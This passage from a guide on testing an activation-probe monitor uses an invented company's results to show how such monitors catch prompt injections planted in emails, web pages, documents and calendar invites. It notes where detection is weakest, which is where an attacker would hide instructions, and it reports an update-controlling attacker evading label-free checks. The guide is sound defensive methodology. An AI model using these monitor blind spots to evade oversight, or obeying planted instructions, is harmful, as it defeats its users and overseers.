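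The plan includes the harmless instructions because of a result in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026). Li and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, to detect malicious banners pasted onto screenshots of web pages. The probe separated these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced each banner's words with gibberish of the same length, font, colour and position. The probe separated the gibberish from clean screenshots equally well, but its AUROC for telling malicious banners from gibberish was 0.489, about the same as guessing. The original comparison with clean screenshots had not revealed this problem. The probe did somewhat better at telling malicious banners from harmless instructions, with an AUROC of 0.718. There were only 20 test screenshots of each kind, so the intervals are wide, and Li and colleagues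 don't conclude that the probe ignores meaning altogether.

The company's plan also needs a stopping rule. The team runs the attacks in a fixed random order until the assistant has carried out 100 of them or the team has made 1,500 attempts. If the team reaches 1,500 attempts first, the detection result is inconclusive. Nobody looks at the monitor's scores until all the labels are final, because a team that could see them might stop when the detection rate happened to be high. Stopping at the hundredth unsafe run doesn't bias the detection result, since it depends only on what the assistant did.

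If a mechanism test fails, the team repairs the fault and repeats all seven tests before it uses any live test cases. If the live test fails, the team needs new test cases for any repaired monitor and has to mention the earlier failure in the later report.

The plan lists everything that must stay the same:

- the model's exact weights, identified by a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and their numerical precision
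- the full text of the standing instructions and the chat format
- the sampling settings, which the company copies from Gao's AgentDojo test: a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 and at most 512 new tokens per response
- layer 14, counting from zero, read at the last token before each action
- the probe's weights, the text filter and the code that combines scores
- the attacks, their order and the rule for labelling runs

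Rehearsing the whole procedure on a few tasks that won't count is worthwhile. Li and colleagues fixed their acceptance criteria before training any probe on real data, but two of the criteria were useless. One concerned how far the agent strayed in the step after an attack, which was always zero because their method replaced the agent's actions with recorded ones. The other concerned the effect of stopping the agent after an alarm, but only 0.5% of the agent's outputs were valid actions to begin with. A short rehearsal would probably have exposed both problems. Li and colleagues rightly list the two among five departures from their plan.

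### Registering the plan

A plan on the team's own computer is easy to edit later, so the team should store a dated copy somewhere it can't alter. This is called preregistration, and medical researchers have long used it for clinical trials. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on AI agents need it even more than experiments on people, because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro demonstrated this with a simulated study of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

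Acceptance tests carry the same risk. A monitor with a true detection rate just under 80% has about a 4.7% chance of catching at least 87 of 100 attacks. If the team tries 20 such monitors, each on its own set of attacks, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes. Researchers using Vaccaro's template therefore report how many prompts and models they tried during development, along with exact model versions, complete prompts and rules for excluding runs.

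Plans often have to change, and the record should show when and why. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March, before the model's release, and filed improved ones on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One had made a rival forecasting method look worse than it was. The other, a copying error that gave 74 incidents per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, had made their own method look better. Correcting the mistakes raised the *p*-value for their method's advantage over the rival from 0.006 to 0.047, and they stopped calling that result confirmatory. They also report that, in their other main comparison, their forecasts were no better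 overall than assuming that nothing would change.

Shire and Kim's register is the best model for a monitor test because it includes everything, not just the successes.

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Held | 69 |
| Failed | 24 |
| Not supported | 5 |
| Refuted | 3 |
| Withdrawn, undefined or inconclusive | 6 |
| Made no prediction | 30 |
| Total | 137 |

At least 16 of the 24 failed predictions overestimated the effect, which readers would not learn from the successful predictions alone. One of the failed predictions matters a good deal for safety. Shire and Kim expected that no single attacker could evade both of their label-free checks on an updated model. But an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection for one of three targeted kinds of harm, in three of five attempts, without triggering either check.

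A weakness of the register is that it sits in the researchers' own repository. The dated entries for 83 of the 88 predictions behind the paper's claims precede the recorded times of the results, but outsiders have to ask for the server log that would confirm the dates. The invented company should use a public registry. If its plan is confidential, it can publish the plan's hash and reveal the text later.

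### An invented result

Every number from here to the end of the permitted sentences is invented. All seven mechanism tests passed. The live test then gave these results.

| Test cases | Tasks | Alarms from the probe | Rate (95% interval) | Alarms from the text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant carried out a planted instruction | 100 | 58 | 58% (48% to 68%) | 41 |
| Assistant ignored a planted instruction | 776 | 233 | 30% (27% to 33%) | 201 |
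| Harmless instruction in the same place | 100 | 22 | 22% (14% to 31%) | 6 |
| Ordinary tasks | 300 | 8 | 2.7% (1% to 5%) | 10 |

The monitor met the false-alarm criterion but failed the detection criterion, catching 58 attacks instead of the required 87. Its AUROC for separating successful attacks from ordinary tasks was 0.93 (interval 0.89 to 0.97).

The probe caught 28 attacks that the text filter missed, and the filter caught 11 that the probe missed, for a gain of 17 percentage points with an interval of 5 to 29. So the evidence reaches the second of Gao's levels but not the third. The probe's alarms on harmless instructions suggest that it partly detects whether outside text contains any instruction at all.

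The result for calendar invitations was an abstention, because only 38 of the calibration tasks involved one and certifying a separate threshold required 59. The team had drawn the tasks at random, so when it wrote the plan it couldn't know how many would involve invitations.

The results also varied by source.

| Source of the text | Attacks caught | Detection rate (95% interval) | False alarms on ordinary tasks |
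|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 36 of 45 | 80% (65% to 90%) | 2 of 124 |
| Web pages | 17 of 30 | 57% (37% to 75%) | 5 of 79 |
| Shared documents | 4 of 15 | 27% (8% to 55%) | 1 of 60 |
| Calendar invitations | 1 of 10 | 10% (0.3% to 45%) | 0 of 37 |

The overall 58% depends on this mixture. The monitor caught about a quarter of attacks in shared documents, so an attacker who noticed this would put the instruction there.

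The team attaches a record of the test conditions to the results so that anyone who copies a number from the report can copy its conditions too.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and precision | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the hash of its weights, in the 16-bit format BF16 |
| Layer and position | Layer 14, counting from zero; last token before each action |
| Prompt format | The model's standard chat format, with the company's standing instructions attached in full |
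| Threshold | 2.41, with an alarm only for scores above it |
| Counts, intervals and groups | The two tables of live results |
| Excluded runs | 17 of 893 attack attempts, all because the software crashed |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, its precision, the prompt format or the sources of text; otherwise six months |

The list should include numerical precision because people change it without much thought. Li and colleagues, for example, loaded a model in a different 16-bit format from the BF16 it was published in, and they disclosed the change. The record should also include software versions. Some of Shire and Kim's older records lack them, including the records of how they extracted the activations for the first part of their study.

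The excluded runs need the same worst-case calculation as uncertain labels. If all 17 crashed runs had been successful attacks that the monitor missed, the detection rate would be 58 out of 117, or 50%. If the monitor had caught all 17, the rate would be 64%, so the monitor fails either way. The six-month expiry is a judgement, made because the company's traffic and the attacks on it will change even if the company changes nothing.

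### From an alarm to a person

An alarm protects nobody if it doesn't reach a reviewer, and published evidence often leaves out whether it does. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a 2026 fellowship at the research organisation GovAI, examines how AI companies monitor the agents that work for their own staff. These monitors are language models that read transcripts afterwards, not activation monitors, but the reporting problem is the same. Anthropic and OpenAI test them by writing synthetic transcripts of attacks and checking whether the monitors flag those transcripts.

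Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reached human review. The second rate may be lower because later filters can discard a flagged transcript. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

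It recommends that companies report the fraction of their models' output they monitor, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reaches a reviewer, the fraction of those that the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. It also recommends using synthetic attacks that resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

The invented company counts each stage. Of 100 successful attacks, the probe flagged 58. The reviewer received 51 of those alarms and recognised 46 as attacks. The delivery test had passed because its single planted alarm arrived. During the live test, a filter meant to remove duplicates merged alarms about the same user, and seven never reached the reviewer. The whole system therefore detected 46% of the attacks, with an interval of 36% to 56%.

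### Permitted and forbidden sentences

Li and colleagues list the claims that their evidence allows and those it doesn't. They may write that "the probe distinguishes clean from this attack surface on this split", but not that it detects malicious content. The company can do the same, and should draft the sentences for a pass, a failure and an abstention before the test, when nobody yet has a result to defend. These are the ones its evidence permits:

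- "All seven mechanism tests passed. They used planted signals and do not measure detection of real attacks."
- "The monitor failed its acceptance test. It raised an alarm on 58 of 100 tasks in which the assistant carried out a planted instruction (95% interval 48% to 68%); the plan required 87."
- "At the same threshold, it raised false alarms on 8 of 300 ordinary tasks (1% to 5%)."
- "It caught 17 percentage points more of these attacks than our text filter did (5 to 29)."
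- "We could not certify a separate threshold for calendar invitations, because we had 38 calibration tasks and needed 59."
- "Of the 100 attacks, 46 reached our reviewer and were recognised."

Other sentences sound similar, and each contains a true number or comes close to one, but the evidence does not support them.

| Forbidden sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The monitor passed seven of its eight tests." | It counts a software check and the live test as equals |
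| "With an AUROC of 0.93, the monitor reliably detects planted instructions." | At the threshold in use, it missed 42 of 100 |
| "The monitor recognises malicious instructions." | It also flagged 22 of 100 harmless ones |
| "The monitor meets our 80% target for emails." | The team singled out emails after seeing the results, and the true rate could be 65% |
| "There are no false alarms on calendar invitations." | None in 37 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to about 8% |
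| "The probe reveals when the assistant intends to betray the user." | The labels record actions, not intentions |

The company may still decide to use the monitor. The probe catches attacks that the text filter misses and raises few false alarms, so running both may well be worthwhile. But the company should say that it is adding a monitor that failed its acceptance test, and it shouldn't give the assistant more freedom because the monitor is in place.

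### A minimum version for small teams

This testing may be a lot of work for a team of two or three people, mostly because they have to collect independent tasks and check labels. The computing is a smaller part of the work. Li and colleagues ran about 2,900 inputs through their 7-billion-parameter model in 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and training a probe took less than ten seconds. Live runs take longer because the agent has to work through each task.

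A minimum version could have five parts:

1. A one-page plan with the eight fields and the pass criteria, lodged with a public registry.
2. The seven mechanism tests.
3. A threshold at the highest score among 59 independent safe tasks.
4. A check on 30 new safe tasks, which fails if three or more raise an alarm.
5. A live test on 30 unsafe runs, which passes if the monitor catches at least 20.

With 59 safe tasks, the team can certify a 5% limit on false alarms. Three or more alarms among 30 new tasks would suggest that these tasks differ from the calibration tasks, because that many alarms would occur less than 4% of the time if the two sets were alike. Catching 20 of 30 attacks shows with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least half of attacks like these. A monitor that really catches 80% would pass the live test 97% of the time. If the agent carries out about one attack in nine,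 as in the invented test, the team needs roughly 270 attempts to collect 30 unsafe runs.

The claim is therefore weaker: "At a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, the monitor caught at least half of attacks like those we tested." That could justify using the monitor's alarms to choose which runs a person reads first, with every existing safeguard kept, but not blocking users automatically or removing another monitor. If the probe also ranks the unsafe runs above the safe ones, the test supports only the first level of Gao's scale, that the information is accessible. Scoring the same runs with a text monitor takes little extra work and might support the second level, but with 30 unsafe runs, only a large gain would be distinguishable from chance.

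Some teams won't be able to collect even 30 unsafe runs, because their agent rarely does anything wrong. They can still run the mechanism tests and report that the monitor works on planted signals but that its detection rate is unknown.
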